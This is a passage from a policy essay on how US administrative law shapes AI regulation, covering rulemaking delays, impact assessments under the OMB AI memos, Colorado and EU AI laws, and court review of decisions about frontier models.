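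In July 2024 the NIST office that later became CAISI published draft guidance for developers on preventing the misuse of powerful AI models, and asked for comments. The second draft, in January 2025, added advice on models that anyone can download and more detail on biological and cyber dangers. NIST did not have to ask for comments, because this was guidance rather than a rule. The episode therefore supports asking outsiders for their views but gives no reason to make the full legal procedure compulsory, so it is compatible with Bagley's argument.

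### The dispute over ossification

Legal scholars use the term "ossification" for the complaint that accumulated procedure makes agencies slow to adopt rules or unwilling to try. The idea spread widely in the 1990s, mostly on the basis of case studies. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) checks it against data on the rules that the Department of the Interior put out for comment from 1950 to 1990, a total of 2,792 proposals and 2,718 final rules. It compares the years up to 1975 with the later period, when the courts, Congress and the White House had supposedly clogged the process.

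The department kept issuing rules. It proposed 40 to 70 a year around 1960, well over 100 a year in the late 1970s, and 136 in 1988. It finished most rules within a year of proposing them and the great majority within two. The trend varied by agency. The Fish and Wildlife Service issued far more rules in the 1980s than in the 1960s, while the Bureau of Indian Affairs issued fewer than it had in the 1970s.

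Yackee and Yackee's earlier study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), used data on all active rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. It found that procedures might even speed rules up, although the effect shrank or reversed for proposals that had been waiting a long time. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) called the study careful but unlikely to settle the question. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification?* also dismisses the ossification thesis as argument by anecdote. Cato is a libertarian think tank skeptical of regulation, so the dispute doesn't divide neatly into left and right.

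Pierce replied that the Yackees had measured the wrong thing. He agrees that most rules are uncontroversial and go through easily, but he thinks ossification affects only high-stakes, controversial rules, roughly the hundred a year that the White House classes as economically significant. He argues that these rules barely affect an average taken over thousands of routine ones. He also rejects the Yackees' use of the mid-1970s as a dividing line, because courts had imposed some of their heaviest demands before then and the Supreme Court removed several of them in 1973 and 1978.

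His other objection is that the Yackees measured from the proposal, when much of the work was already done. In the sample of EPA air rules, the stage before the proposal took about four years on average and the stage after it about a year and a half. Pierce applied that ratio to Interior's rules and concluded that most had taken six to eight years. This is a stretch, because he assumed that Interior drafts as slowly as the EPA and started from the two-year figure when most of the rules had taken a year or less. For a rule that took one year after its proposal, the same ratio gives a total of less than four years.

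Bagley sides with Pierce and adds that a count of rules does not measure their strength. An agency that fears lawsuits may issue many weak rules instead of a few strong ones. He also thinks the number of rules should have risen as technology advanced, so a steady count could still reflect a slowdown.

Pierce seems right that the Yackees' averages reveal little about major rules. But he admits that the evidence on those rules comes mostly from studies of one or a few rules each, and he calls the lack of a systematic study a major gap. More recent figures do not fill it, because they cover only parts of the process. For example, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB* counts 449 White House reviews in 2025, 98 of them for economically significant rules, and reports that a review typically takes about two and a half months.

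A reporting duty for AI developers might cost little compared with pollution controls, but some of the world's richest companies would have a stake in it. That makes it more like the controversial rules Pierce has in mind than the average Interior rule, so the EPA figures are probably the better guide. The EPA's air rules in that data took about five and a half years on average, even though Congress had set deadlines for them.

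### A timetable for an AI rule

Even an agency that drafted instantly would need most of a year to issue a major rule in the usual way.

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| OIRA reviews the proposal | up to 90 |
| The public comments | 60 |
| OIRA reviews the final rule | up to 90 |
| The rule waits while Congress considers it | 60 |
| Total | up to 300 |

The total leaves out the time needed to write the proposal, read and answer the comments, and revise the rule. It also assumes that OIRA meets its deadline, which it often misses. But two reviews of typical length would bring the total down to about 270 days, and the APA does not require a comment period as long as 60 days. Publication also takes time. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, that long and complex rules can take weeks to process.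 The department had sometimes started the 60-day wait before official publication, which left Congress less time than the law intends.

In 2026 the leading developers have been releasing frontier models every few weeks or months. A company that released one every two months would release five in 300 days, and more than 30 in the time the EPA's air rules took.

How much the delay matters depends on what the rule requires. A duty to report security breaches applies to next year's models as well as this year's, so the agency doesn't have to start again with each release. The delay leaves an initial gap, but the rule is still useful when it takes effect. A rule that names particular tests, or sets a fixed threshold for which models it covers, is more likely to be out of date on the day it takes effect. The agency would then have to amend it, though that may take less time than issuing the original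 rule. The EPA revised about 70 percent of its air rules after issuing them, and most of the revisions did not go through notice and comment.

The Commerce Department's attempt at a reporting rule shows which stages of rulemaking can take time. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the department to collect information from the developers of the most powerful models. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent system. Any company planning a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations would have to notify the department every quarter and then answer questions, including about its security and the results of its safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have to report. The department allowed 30 days for comments and asked specifically about the thresholds, the quarterly schedule and how it should store the information. It had not issued a final rule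 by January 20, 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order.

The comment period took up 30 of the 448 days between the order and its revocation, while drafting the proposal took more than ten months. Some of the drafting time may have gone into preparing for comments and lawsuits, but the dates alone don't show how much. The case does fit Bagley's account of how delay favors the status quo, because an election came before the rule was finished. A finished rule would have been harder to remove, since repeal normally requires notice and comment too, though the new administration could have declined to enforce it.

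### Acting first and taking comments later

The APA lets agencies avoid the delay of notice and comment for some rules. As the Yackees note, it exempts rules on military and foreign affairs, agency management, grants, loans and public property. Agencies can still ask for comments on exempt rules. The Interior Department argued for years that the public property exemption covered most of its work, but in 1958 it adopted a policy of using notice and comment whenever feasible.

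Any agency can also skip notice and comment for "good cause," meaning that the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The agency has to explain why in the rule, and a court can reject the explanation. Agencies using this exception often issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before they consider public comments. For changes they expect nobody to oppose, they can use a direct final rule, which takes effect unless someone objects.

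GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) examined 116 major interim final rules and 12 major direct final rules from January 2013 to January 2025. Fifty-five of the 128 rules were responses to COVID-19, and agencies cited good cause for 41 of those. The rest averaged about six a year, so agencies use these procedures regularly but not often for major rules. Agencies asked for comments on 99 percent of the interim final rules and received some on 94 percent. But they saved time partly by doing less analysis, reporting on the economic effects of only about two-thirds of all the rules in the sample and a smaller share of the pandemic rules.

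The good cause exception would suit some AI rules better than others. An agency that had just learned of a serious danger in models already on the market would have a strong argument for acting at once. The argument would be weaker if the agency said only that AI moves quickly, because that is no surprise and the same reasoning would excuse every AI rule from comment. The foreign affairs exemption fits technology export controls, which mostly have their own exemption. It would not fit well with a domestic rule requiring American companies to report breaches.

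The Commerce Department took the faster route with the AI diffusion rule, publishing it as an interim final rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips. Eighteen close allies faced almost no restrictions, and countries under arms embargoes, such as China, could not buy the chips. Most other countries had caps, which they could raise by meeting security standards or reaching an agreement with Washington. The rule also restricted the export of model weights, the numbers that encode what a trained model has learned, for models above a computing threshold taken from Biden's 2023 order. It exempted models whose weights were already public.

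The department gave the public 120 days after publication to comment, and companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until May 15, 2025. Opponents went outside the comment process. In April seven Republican senators wrote to the commerce secretary, arguing that the rule burdened American companies and would push other countries toward cheap Chinese substitutes. On May 13 the department said it would rescind the rule, which it called "overly complex, overly bureaucratic," and replace it with a simpler one.

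Earlier comments on the diffusion rule might have produced a simpler system, or at least shown the department how strong the opposition was. They probably would not have saved the rule, because the new administration disagreed with its basic approach. The reporting proposal also failed, even though it had gone out for comment. Skipping comment let the Biden administration finish the diffusion rule before it left office, but the new administration could drop it just as quickly by telling enforcement staff not to apply it, which also required no comment period.

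## Impact statements, from environmental law to AI

An impact statement makes an agency produce knowledge for its decision itself, while public comment brings in knowledge from outsiders. Researchers worried about government AI borrowed the idea of impact statements from environmental law, under which agencies have written them since 1970.

### A duty to study harm, not to avoid it

NEPA's "detailed statement" must describe the reasonably foreseeable effects of the proposed action, the harms the agency can't avoid, the resources the action would permanently use up, and the alternatives, including doing nothing. The agency publishes a draft, takes comments from the public and other agencies, and answers them in a final version before it decides.

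Few federal actions need a full environmental impact statement. Agencies exempt routine kinds of work and write a shorter environmental assessment when they aren't sure how serious the effects will be. In 2014 GAO reported a White House estimate that about 95 percent of actions under NEPA fall into exempt categories and less than 1 percent need a full statement.

In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court settled that NEPA requires an agency to study environmental harm but not to avoid it. The Forest Service planned to permit a ski resort in Washington State that threatened a mountain valley's air quality and mule deer herd. An appeals court faulted the agency for going ahead without a complete plan to limit the damage. The justices unanimously disagreed, writing that NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action." They wrote that the Forest Service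 could have approved the resort even if it expected to lose every deer, provided it had studied the loss first.

As a result, opponents of a project can't argue in court that deer matter more than skiing. They have to look for something missing from the study instead, so the agency protects itself by leaving nothing out.

In 2020 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, reported that final impact statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages. The 1,276 statements in its data for 2010 to 2018 took an average of four and a half years, from the notice that starts the study to the final decision. The median was three and a half years, and a quarter took more than six. These times include any time the sponsor spent looking for money or redesigning the project, so they don't measure how much time NEPA itself adds. In 2023 Congress set limits of two years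 and 150 pages (300 for unusually complex projects), though appendices don't count toward the page limit.

### Whether the studies change decisions

Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, is the classic evidence that impact statements do some good. NEPA led both agencies to hire environmental specialists. Taylor argued that these specialists had influence because environmental groups, other agencies and judges read what they wrote, and that these readers depended on the specialists for information. Agencies tended to drop the worst options early or add affordable protections, but they seldom canceled a project.

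Taylor's evidence comes from two agencies in NEPA's early years, and nobody can know how the same projects would have turned out without the law. But his explanation is more useful than a count of changed projects because it identifies what a policy modeled on NEPA would need. Impact statements did little by themselves, but they worked where an agency employed people who understood the harm and faced critics who could make trouble for it.

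The Supreme Court has since made it harder for critics to challenge impact statements in court. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railroad that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal railroad regulator had written a statement of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court found it inadequate, partly because it did not fully examine the extra drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, told courts to defer substantially to an agency's choices about what a statement covers and in how much detail. He wrote that the agency did not have to study separate projects that it does not regulate, and that a flaw in a statement does not automatically justify canceling the approval. Three justices agreed only with the result, on the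 narrower ground that the regulator could not have rejected the railroad because of what other companies did with the oil.

Kavanaugh complained that a "legislative acorn" had grown into a "judicial oak," which is close to Bagley's account of the APA. Agencies must still write impact statements after the ruling, but they face less legal risk if a statement is imperfect, so they may come to write shorter ones. If Taylor was right that specialists inside an agency relied on the threat of a lawsuit to make their colleagues listen, the ruling also takes away some of their leverage.

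### The budget office's draft for government AI

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces how a similar duty reached federal AI. In 2016, researchers studying fairness in machine learning drafted a "social impact statement" for algorithms. Calls for legally required assessments soon followed, including one from Selbst, a law professor. In 2022, the White House science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding white paper that Friedler, a computer scientist, helped write. It recommended testing, notice and access to a human decision-maker, among other protections.

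In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that includes OIRA, to require agencies that use AI to follow many of these practices. OMB published a draft two days later and asked for comments, as a 2020 statute required.

The strictest duties applied to "rights-impacting" AI. A system counted if its output served as "a basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or their access to government benefits. The draft presumed that AI met this test if it controlled or meaningfully influenced decisions about access to "government benefits or services," a phrase it left undefined. An agency that wanted to use such a system had to:

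- write an AI impact assessment and test the system in real conditions
- consult the groups it would affect
- look for bias and reduce it
- keep monitoring the system once it was running
- notify people whom its decisions harmed
- give people a way to contest the outcome, and to choose a human instead

All of these duties fell on agencies as users of AI.

### Bagley and the post office

In January 2024 Bagley and Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, criticized the draft in an opinion article in The Hill, *Runaway bureaucracy could make common uses of AI worse, even mail delivery*. They noted that Biden's order treated private companies lightly and government agencies strictly. They accepted that some government uses of AI, such as in air traffic control, are dangerous, but objected to applying the whole list of procedures to every government service.

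Their main example was handwriting recognition at the Postal Service, which has used machines to read ZIP codes since 1965 and handles more than 400 million pieces of mail a day. Sorting a letter is arguably a government service, and the machine that reads the address is a crude form of AI. They argued that the draft, read literally, might require the Postal Service to write an impact assessment for the machine, reach out to affected groups, explain its decisions, set up an appeal process and let people opt out of having a computer read their envelopes.

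Ho and Bagley admitted that this sounds absurd, since agencies could waive the requirements and surely would have done so for envelopes. But they answered that officials are notoriously averse to risk and would read the rules as a warning that it is worse to try AI and fail than never to try. They also thought the draft wrongly treated new technology as riskier than existing practice. Much of what agencies do is sorting similar-looking cases, such as tax returns with and without errors, and people do this slowly and make mistakes. Leaving things as they are would harm the people waiting for benefits, whom the rules were supposed to protect.

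Bagley connected the article to his older argument in *Artificial Intelligence in Government Services*, a Yale Journal on Regulation blog post. He wrote that anxiety that government might do bad things produces inflexible rules that stop it from doing good ones, and he called this "the procedure fetish." For details, he referred readers to a letter that Ho and five colleagues had submitted to OMB on November 30, 2023.

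Bagley did not sign that letter, which is more favorable to the draft than his post suggests. The group, cited as Stanford RegLab (2023) after Ho's research lab, praised the requirement to test AI in real conditions as one of the draft's most important elements and supported giving each agency a chief AI officer. The signers, who included a former justice of California's Supreme Court and a former Social Security appeals judge, had practical complaints.

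One objection was that the definition was too broad. It could cover campsite permits, the price a postal clerk charges for a package, and more than 700,000 tax audits a year. It also ignored differences in how an agency uses AI. A disability office might use AI to make paper records searchable, to decide which cases a judge sees first, or to check a draft decision for errors, while the judge still decides every case. The letter argued that treating all of these uses as equally dangerous would discourage the safest improvements. The IRS still had employees typing in digits from paper returns, with 10.2 million returns waiting, although computers had been able to read digits for decades.

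Other complaints concerned particular steps. People denied benefits can usually appeal already, so a separate appeal for AI would duplicate that process. Explaining an AI system's part in each decision might be technically impossible, or useless to the person reading the explanation. A duty to consult affected groups makes sense for a public chatbot, but for a tool that selects tax returns to audit, it would require the IRS to consult tax cheats. The draft also barred agencies from using a tool with significant disparities between groups that they could not reduce, even if the human decisions it replaced were more biased.

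RegLab took its general principle from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that the procedure a person is owed depends on what they stand to lose, how much an extra safeguard would reduce mistakes, and how much it would burden the government. The letter asked OMB to limit the heaviest duties to AI that was "the principal basis" for a decision.

The postal example is a good criticism of the draft's definition but weak evidence against impact assessments, since a narrower definition solves the problem. RegLab's proposals would have kept an assessment for an algorithm that decides who gets disability benefits, so Bagley's label, "procedure fetish", overstates the dispute.

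### How often human decisions go wrong

Jennifer Pahlka, a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States, signed the RegLab letter and made its argument in Senate testimony a few weeks later. Pahlka (2024), in *Jennifer Pahlka on harnessing AI to improve government services and customer experience*, said that in many areas the status quo is "frankly not worth protecting." She said that one in six decisions about eligibility for food stamps (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP) was substantively wrong, and that the error rate rose to 44 percent when procedural errors were included.

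The critics describe the 44 percent figure in different ways. RegLab applied it to human decisions on eligibility in general, while Ho, in testimony that Bagley quoted, applied it to denials. The figure comes from the Agriculture Department's checks on cases in which a state denied, suspended or ended someone's benefits. It includes mistakes such as sending a defective notice, so it does not mean that people wrongly lost benefits 44 percent of the time. Much of it apparently consists of failures to follow procedure, which makes it slightly awkward for critics of procedure to use.

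Pahlka's figure of one in six is high enough to support comparing AI with the existing process rather than with perfection. Pahlka's figures weaken the case for an automatic right to a human, but they also strengthen the case for testing, because an agency can't know that a tool makes fewer errors than its staff until it has tested both.

Pahlka herself called Biden's order a reasonable balance and thought the number of constraints mattered less than whether agencies had people who could apply them sensibly. She told senators about software for GPS satellites that ran years late and billions of dollars over budget because one component broke it. The law did not require the component, though engineers believed it did. Under a 1996 statute, OMB had to issue general guidance on making systems work together. OMB mentioned the component in that guidance as an example, and cautious officials gradually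 turned the example into a requirement. She feared the same would happen to guidance on AI. This is a better argument than the post office example because it explains how a sensible document can produce an absurd result that nobody intended.

### The final memo and the case for safeguards

OMB issued the final version, M-24-10, in March 2024. It narrowed the definition to AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision, almost exactly the wording RegLab had proposed. Others may have asked for the same change, but public comment, a procedure Bagley criticizes, seems to have helped limit a set of procedures he disliked.

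Most of the duties remained. In the impact assessment, agencies had to state the system's purpose and expected benefit, its risks, and the quality of the data. They also had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, which partly answers the complaint that the draft ignored the status quo. A chief AI officer or an advisory board had to review the system independently. People kept their rights to notice and, with exceptions, to a human alternative. Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to comply or stop using the system. NEPA has no equivalent of that last rule, since it allows an agency to proceed with a harmful action after properly studying the harm.

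Governments had already harmed many people by automating decisions carelessly. Ho and Bagley themselves mention Michigan, where faulty software led the state to accuse 34,000 people of unemployment insurance fraud and bill some of them $100,000. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the automated findings and concluded that 93 percent were wrong. Australia's "robodebt" scheme spread people's annual income evenly over the year and treated any mismatch with what they had reported as a sign of overpayment. A federal court found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

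A test on a few hundred cases would probably have exposed both problems, since that is enough to detect an error rate near 93 percent. Better appeals might have helped less, because many people who get a frightening letter from the government simply pay, and RegLab cites a long line of research finding that individual notices and appeals are poor at correcting systematic errors.

The AI memos would not have applied to either case, because OMB has no authority over how a state or a foreign government runs its own software. The memos also exclude software that only follows rules written by people, even though they warn agencies that no system is "too simple" to count as AI. Such software caused much of what went wrong in Michigan and Australia. An agency could therefore avoid an assessment by using a cruder tool, which may be more dangerous.

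Friedler and Selbst defend the memos' procedural duties on the ground that OMB has no practical way to measure outcomes, a problem Bagley's argument does not address. Friedler contributed to the 2024 memo, so she is not a neutral judge of it. Agencies reported more than two thousand uses of AI in 2024, from detecting invasive bullfrogs to estimating a veteran's risk of suicide. OMB has one small technical office, without experts in either subject. It can't judge whether each system gives good results, but it can check whether an agency ran a test, wrote down the risks and had someone independent review them.

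Friedler and Selbst also explain why general principles are not enough. NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk does not specify how much risk an organization should accept, so an organization that tolerates a lot of risk can follow it and do almost nothing.

Canada's approach is closer to the tailoring that RegLab wanted. An official fills out a questionnaire about a planned system, with questions such as how high the stakes are and whether its decisions are reversible, and the answers produce a score. A higher score means heavier duties and approval from someone more senior. The official publishes the result. But safeguards can lower the score, so an agency may be able to offset a serious risk in one area with precautions in another.

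### What the Trump administration kept

After revoking Biden's order, President Trump told OMB to revise the memo. The replacement, M-25-21, came out in April 2025. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) found the continuity more striking than the changes, and Friedler and Selbst agree.

| | 2023 draft | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's role in the decision | "A basis" | "A principal basis" | "A principal basis" |
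| Impact assessment | Required | Required | Required |
| Testing before use | Required | Required | Required |
| Notice to people harmed | Required where practical | Required | Dropped |
| Choice of a human instead | Required | Required, with exceptions | Dropped |
| Bias | Find and reduce disparities | Reduce harmful bias, even if lawful | Record effects on civil rights and take "appropriate" steps |
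| Systems that don't comply | Stop using them | Stop using them | Stop using them |

The new memo merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one "high-impact" category and gave agencies until April 2026 to comply. It kept appeals for people harmed by a decision. The assessment must still compare the system with existing agency processes, and an official must now sign to accept the remaining risk.

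The administration also made exceptions easier. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, notes that small, temporary pilot projects are exempt from the full requirements if the chief AI officer approves and tracks them. The officer can also waive a requirement that would be "an unacceptable impediment" to important operations. A waiver lasts a year and is renewable, according to Frazier (2025) in *New White House AI Policies Introduce Government by AI*.

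An administration hostile to red tape dropped special notices and opt-outs, two of the steps RegLab had criticized most, but kept assessment and testing. That is decent evidence that assessment and testing are more than ritual. It isn't conclusive, because some of the same officials had worked on AI policy under earlier presidents, and Friedler and Selbst suspect that nobody wanted to repeat the work of writing a memo and taking public comment on it. They read the removal of the words "equity" and "bias" as a deliberate weakening unrelated to efficiency.

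Agencies may not fully comply with the memo. In 2023, Lawrence, Cui and Ho, whose research Langevin draws on, could verify fewer than 40 percent of the actions that earlier AI orders and laws had required. Nearly half of agencies had not published the required list of their AI uses. Langevin finds that, under the 2025 memo, the Department of Homeland Security has its own framework for identifying high-risk systems and a detailed waiver process, but has not disclosed whether it has granted any waivers. The Labor Department uses a form to assign each use a risk category, but its assessments do not appear to be public. A small agency that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., was still working out its procedures.

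These assessments are cheaper and quicker than NEPA reviews, and outsiders can rarely read them or sue over a bad one. Bagley would count that as an improvement. Taylor's account gives a reason to worry, because an analyst who writes a critical assessment that nobody else will see has to persuade the agency without outside support.

### Assessments by companies

Colorado was the first US state to pass a broad law requiring companies to assess AI they use for important decisions. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describes a duty to use "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. If a company completed an impact assessment, ran a risk management program and took certain other steps, a court would presume it had used reasonable care unless someone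 proved otherwise. HR Dive reported that companies would have to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of a modification. Unlike NEPA, the law required companies to take care to avoid harm as well as assess it.

Colorado's original AI law never took effect. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 2026, and on April 27 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Legislators introduced a replacement on May 1 and passed it by May 12 with few votes against, and the governor signed it two days later. The replacement dropped the original law's impact assessments, risk programs and duty of reasonable care, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

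The replacement focuses on the individual. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) sets out duties that begin on January 1, 2027. A company must tell people when it uses a covered system. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language, and the person can then correct false personal data and ask for a human to reconsider. Developers must give customers technical documentation that includes a system's known limitations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the start.

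Colorado therefore made the opposite choice from the Trump administration, which still requires federal agencies to assess their systems but not to notify the people those systems harm. Colorado companies must notify people but need not assess their systems. The difference has a practical basis, since federal agencies already owe people notice and reasons when they deny benefits, and private employers usually owe a rejected applicant nothing. But if RegLab is right about systematic errors, the notices Colorado kept are a weaker way to find them than assessments would be.

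Colorado's attorney general must still write rules before the new law takes effect, and he published a revised draft on October 6, 2026. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, responded for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. He asked for at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations. Although companies no longer have to write impact assessments, he also asked the attorney general's office to publish one on what the rules would cost businesses.

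The European Union has kept its AI assessment requirements but postponed them. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to identify foreseeable risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. Public bodies and some private companies, such as lenders that score people's credit, must write a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using such a system. In it, they must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm those people might suffer, how people will supervise the system and what the organization will do if something goes wrong. They must then report the results to a regulator.

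Most of these duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act just before that date. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for AI built into products such as machinery. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the sections of the Act on the duties of developers and users.

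As a result, neither law yet provides evidence of whether assessments improve AI products. A narrower law in New York City offers some evidence about compliance. Since 2023, employers there have had to get an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools and publish a summary. The law sets no passing grade, so an employer may publish a bad result and keep using the tool. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audits. Many of the other employers may not have used a covered tool, but employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies, and outsiders can't tell an exempt company from one that ignored the law.

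All these laws cover how an organization uses AI, for example to rank job applicants. The companies that build frontier models face a different kind of paperwork, the published safety framework, which covers what a model might be able to do, no matter who uses it.

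## Court review of decisions about AI

Outsiders can rarely sue over a bad AI impact assessment, but a company usually can sue if an agency orders it to withdraw a model or test it in a particular way. Bagley writes that when an agency's decision has large economic consequences, court review has in effect become the last step of the agency's process.

### What judges examine

In hard-look review, a judge examines the agency's evidence and reasons but does not ask whether it made the best decision. In *State Farm*, the car safety case, the agency had required carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seat belts. It then dropped the requirement because it expected carmakers to choose belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court set that decision aside, largely because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. The agency could still have reached the same result with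 better reasons.

Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts judge an agency's decision only by the reasons the agency gave when it acted. Government lawyers can't add new ones after a lawsuit begins, so an agency has to prepare its defense before it knows who will sue or what they will object to.

Pre-enforcement review lets a company challenge a rule before the agency applies it. Without it, the company would have to break the rule, wait for a penalty and then argue that the rule was unlawful. The Supreme Court endorsed such early lawsuits in *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967). Federal regulators had told drug makers to print a drug's generic name wherever its brand name appeared, and the companies had to replace their labels or risk prosecution. An AI developer would face a similar choice if a rule required it to postpone a release. The drawback of early review is that judges assess the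 rule before anyone has seen how it works.

### Decisions that never reach a judge

The legal scholar David Zaring found in a 2010 article that about one challenge in three succeeds. A typical rule doesn't necessarily have a one-in-three chance of failing in court, because companies choose which rules to challenge, and agencies drop or weaken many of the plans that look vulnerable.

Suppose an agency is choosing between two testing rules for AI developers. It expects the strict rule to prevent 100 serious incidents if it survives a lawsuit, but gives it only an even chance of surviving. It expects the mild rule to prevent 60, and no company would challenge it. The strict rule would prevent 50 on average, so even an agency that cares only about preventing incidents should choose the mild one. Because nobody then sues, court statistics don't include the 40 additional incidents that the strict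 rule would have prevented if upheld.

The threat of a lawsuit can also do good. If the strict rule looked vulnerable because the evidence for it was poor, the agency might collect better evidence.

### Whether courts prevent capture

To see who uses the courts, Bagley collected the reported cases on agency rules from 2015 and 2016 in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., and the appeals court known as the D.C. Circuit. Regulated companies or their trade associations brought 66 of the 106 cases, or 62 percent. Public interest groups took part in 30. He calls the figures rough, partly because one case can cover several rules and many lawsuits never produce a reported opinion. The balance probably also depends on who is president. President Obama's agencies were writing new rules for industry in those years, and public interest groups have more to sue over when an administration is repealing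 rules.

Industry's lead is smaller in court than in public comments, but the count gives little support to the idea that judges protect the public from captured agencies. Bagley argues that this idea depends on five false or doubtful assumptions. To test them on AI, suppose Congress has created an agency that may block the release of any frontier model it considers too dangerous. The agency's testers get a new model to break into a simulated hospital network, and the agency has to decide what to do.

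The idea assumes that an agency expects a lawsuit when it gives in to industry. If the agency blocks the model, the developer will certainly sue, and it has standing to bring a case because its lost sales are a concrete injury. If the agency allows the release, a hospital that fears an attack may not have standing, because a judge could call the added risk to any one hospital speculative. A rival developer might have standing over lost sales, but it would be suing to protect its business.

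An agency might never examine a frontier model. Courts can compel an agency to act only when the law requires it to take a specific step, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). A law saying that the agency "may" block dangerous models does not require any such step. Congress could change this by requiring the agency to decide on every frontier model within, say, sixty days. A court could then enforce the deadline but could not dictate the decision.

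Resisting industry would also have to improve the agency's chances in court, but here it would worsen them. A company with excellent lawyers and most of the technical evidence would sue if the agency blocked its model, while probably no one would sue if the agency allowed the release.

Another assumption is that judges strike down captured decisions more often than honest ones. But a well-organized industry can give an agency thorough, public-spirited reasons for doing what the industry wants. A decision to allow a model's release could rest on hundreds of pages of the developer's test results, while a decision to block it might rest on one short, partly classified government test.

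A judge can check whether the agency ran the test it described, considered the developer's safeguards and treated similar models alike. It is much harder to check whether success in a simulated network predicts attacks on real hospitals, and the experts may not know either. No test can settle how much risk is acceptable. The political scientist Martin Shapiro, whose work the Niskanen Center essay on lawsuits discusses, argued that most contested agency decisions mix scientific uncertainty with value judgments. He wrote that agencies can't admit this under modern administrative law, so they pretend that the evidence settled the matter. If courts demand more detailed reasons, agencies could respond with a more elaborate pretense.

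The benefits of striking down captured decisions must also outweigh the harm of striking down good ones. Bagley doubts that they do, because he thinks people exaggerate how often private interests corrupt agencies. He acknowledges that this is an empirical question, and he has no measurements of the benefits or the harm. In the hospital case, the answer depends on how dangerous the model is, which the agency and the developer dispute.

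Finally, for hard-look review to help, the favoritism has to come from the agency's own choices. It could instead come from Congress, which might have written a weak law under industry pressure, or from the White House, which might order the agency to spare a friendly developer. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit held that an agency does not act arbitrarily when it follows an executive order. Bagley thinks the ruling was probably wrong, but if other judges follow it, hard-look review offers little protection against a favor the president orders.

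### Old statutes and new models

An agency can't make up for a missing legal power by adding procedure. To govern frontier AI without a new act of Congress, it has to rely on an older law. The Commerce Department's failed reporting proposal, for example, relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute for securing military supplies that also lets the government collect information from industry.

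Two recent Supreme Court doctrines make this riskier. Under the 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still give weight to an agency's experience. If the Commerce Department revived its proposal, it would have to show that the best reading of a 1950 law about industrial capacity, and not just a reasonable one, covers quarterly reports on AI safety tests.

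*Loper Bright* lets agencies use their own judgment when Congress clearly gives them a choice. If a new AI law directed an agency to require "appropriate" tests, judges would check that the agency stayed within the law's limits and reasoned sensibly, but the agency would choose the tests.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court found that a rarely used part of the Clean Air Act did not give the EPA clear permission to make the power industry shift away from coal. A license requirement for every frontier model would very likely count as a major question, though a modest reporting duty for a few rich companies might not. An agency relying on an old statute therefore has a reason to keep its plans small.

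Bagley wrote before both decisions, and neither imposes a procedure in his sense. But they increase the imbalance he describes, because they restrict agencies that claim a power but not agencies that leave one unused. They also limit what his reforms could achieve for AI, since an agency freed from notice-and-comment requirements would still need a statute that covers AI.

### A developer singled out

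Government can also treat a single company unfairly, and then the company's readiness to sue becomes an advantage. Such treatment is easy to disguise in frontier AI because there are so few leading developers that an official can target one of them, and much of the evidence is technical or secret. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent much of 2026 in court arguing that the government had treated it this way.

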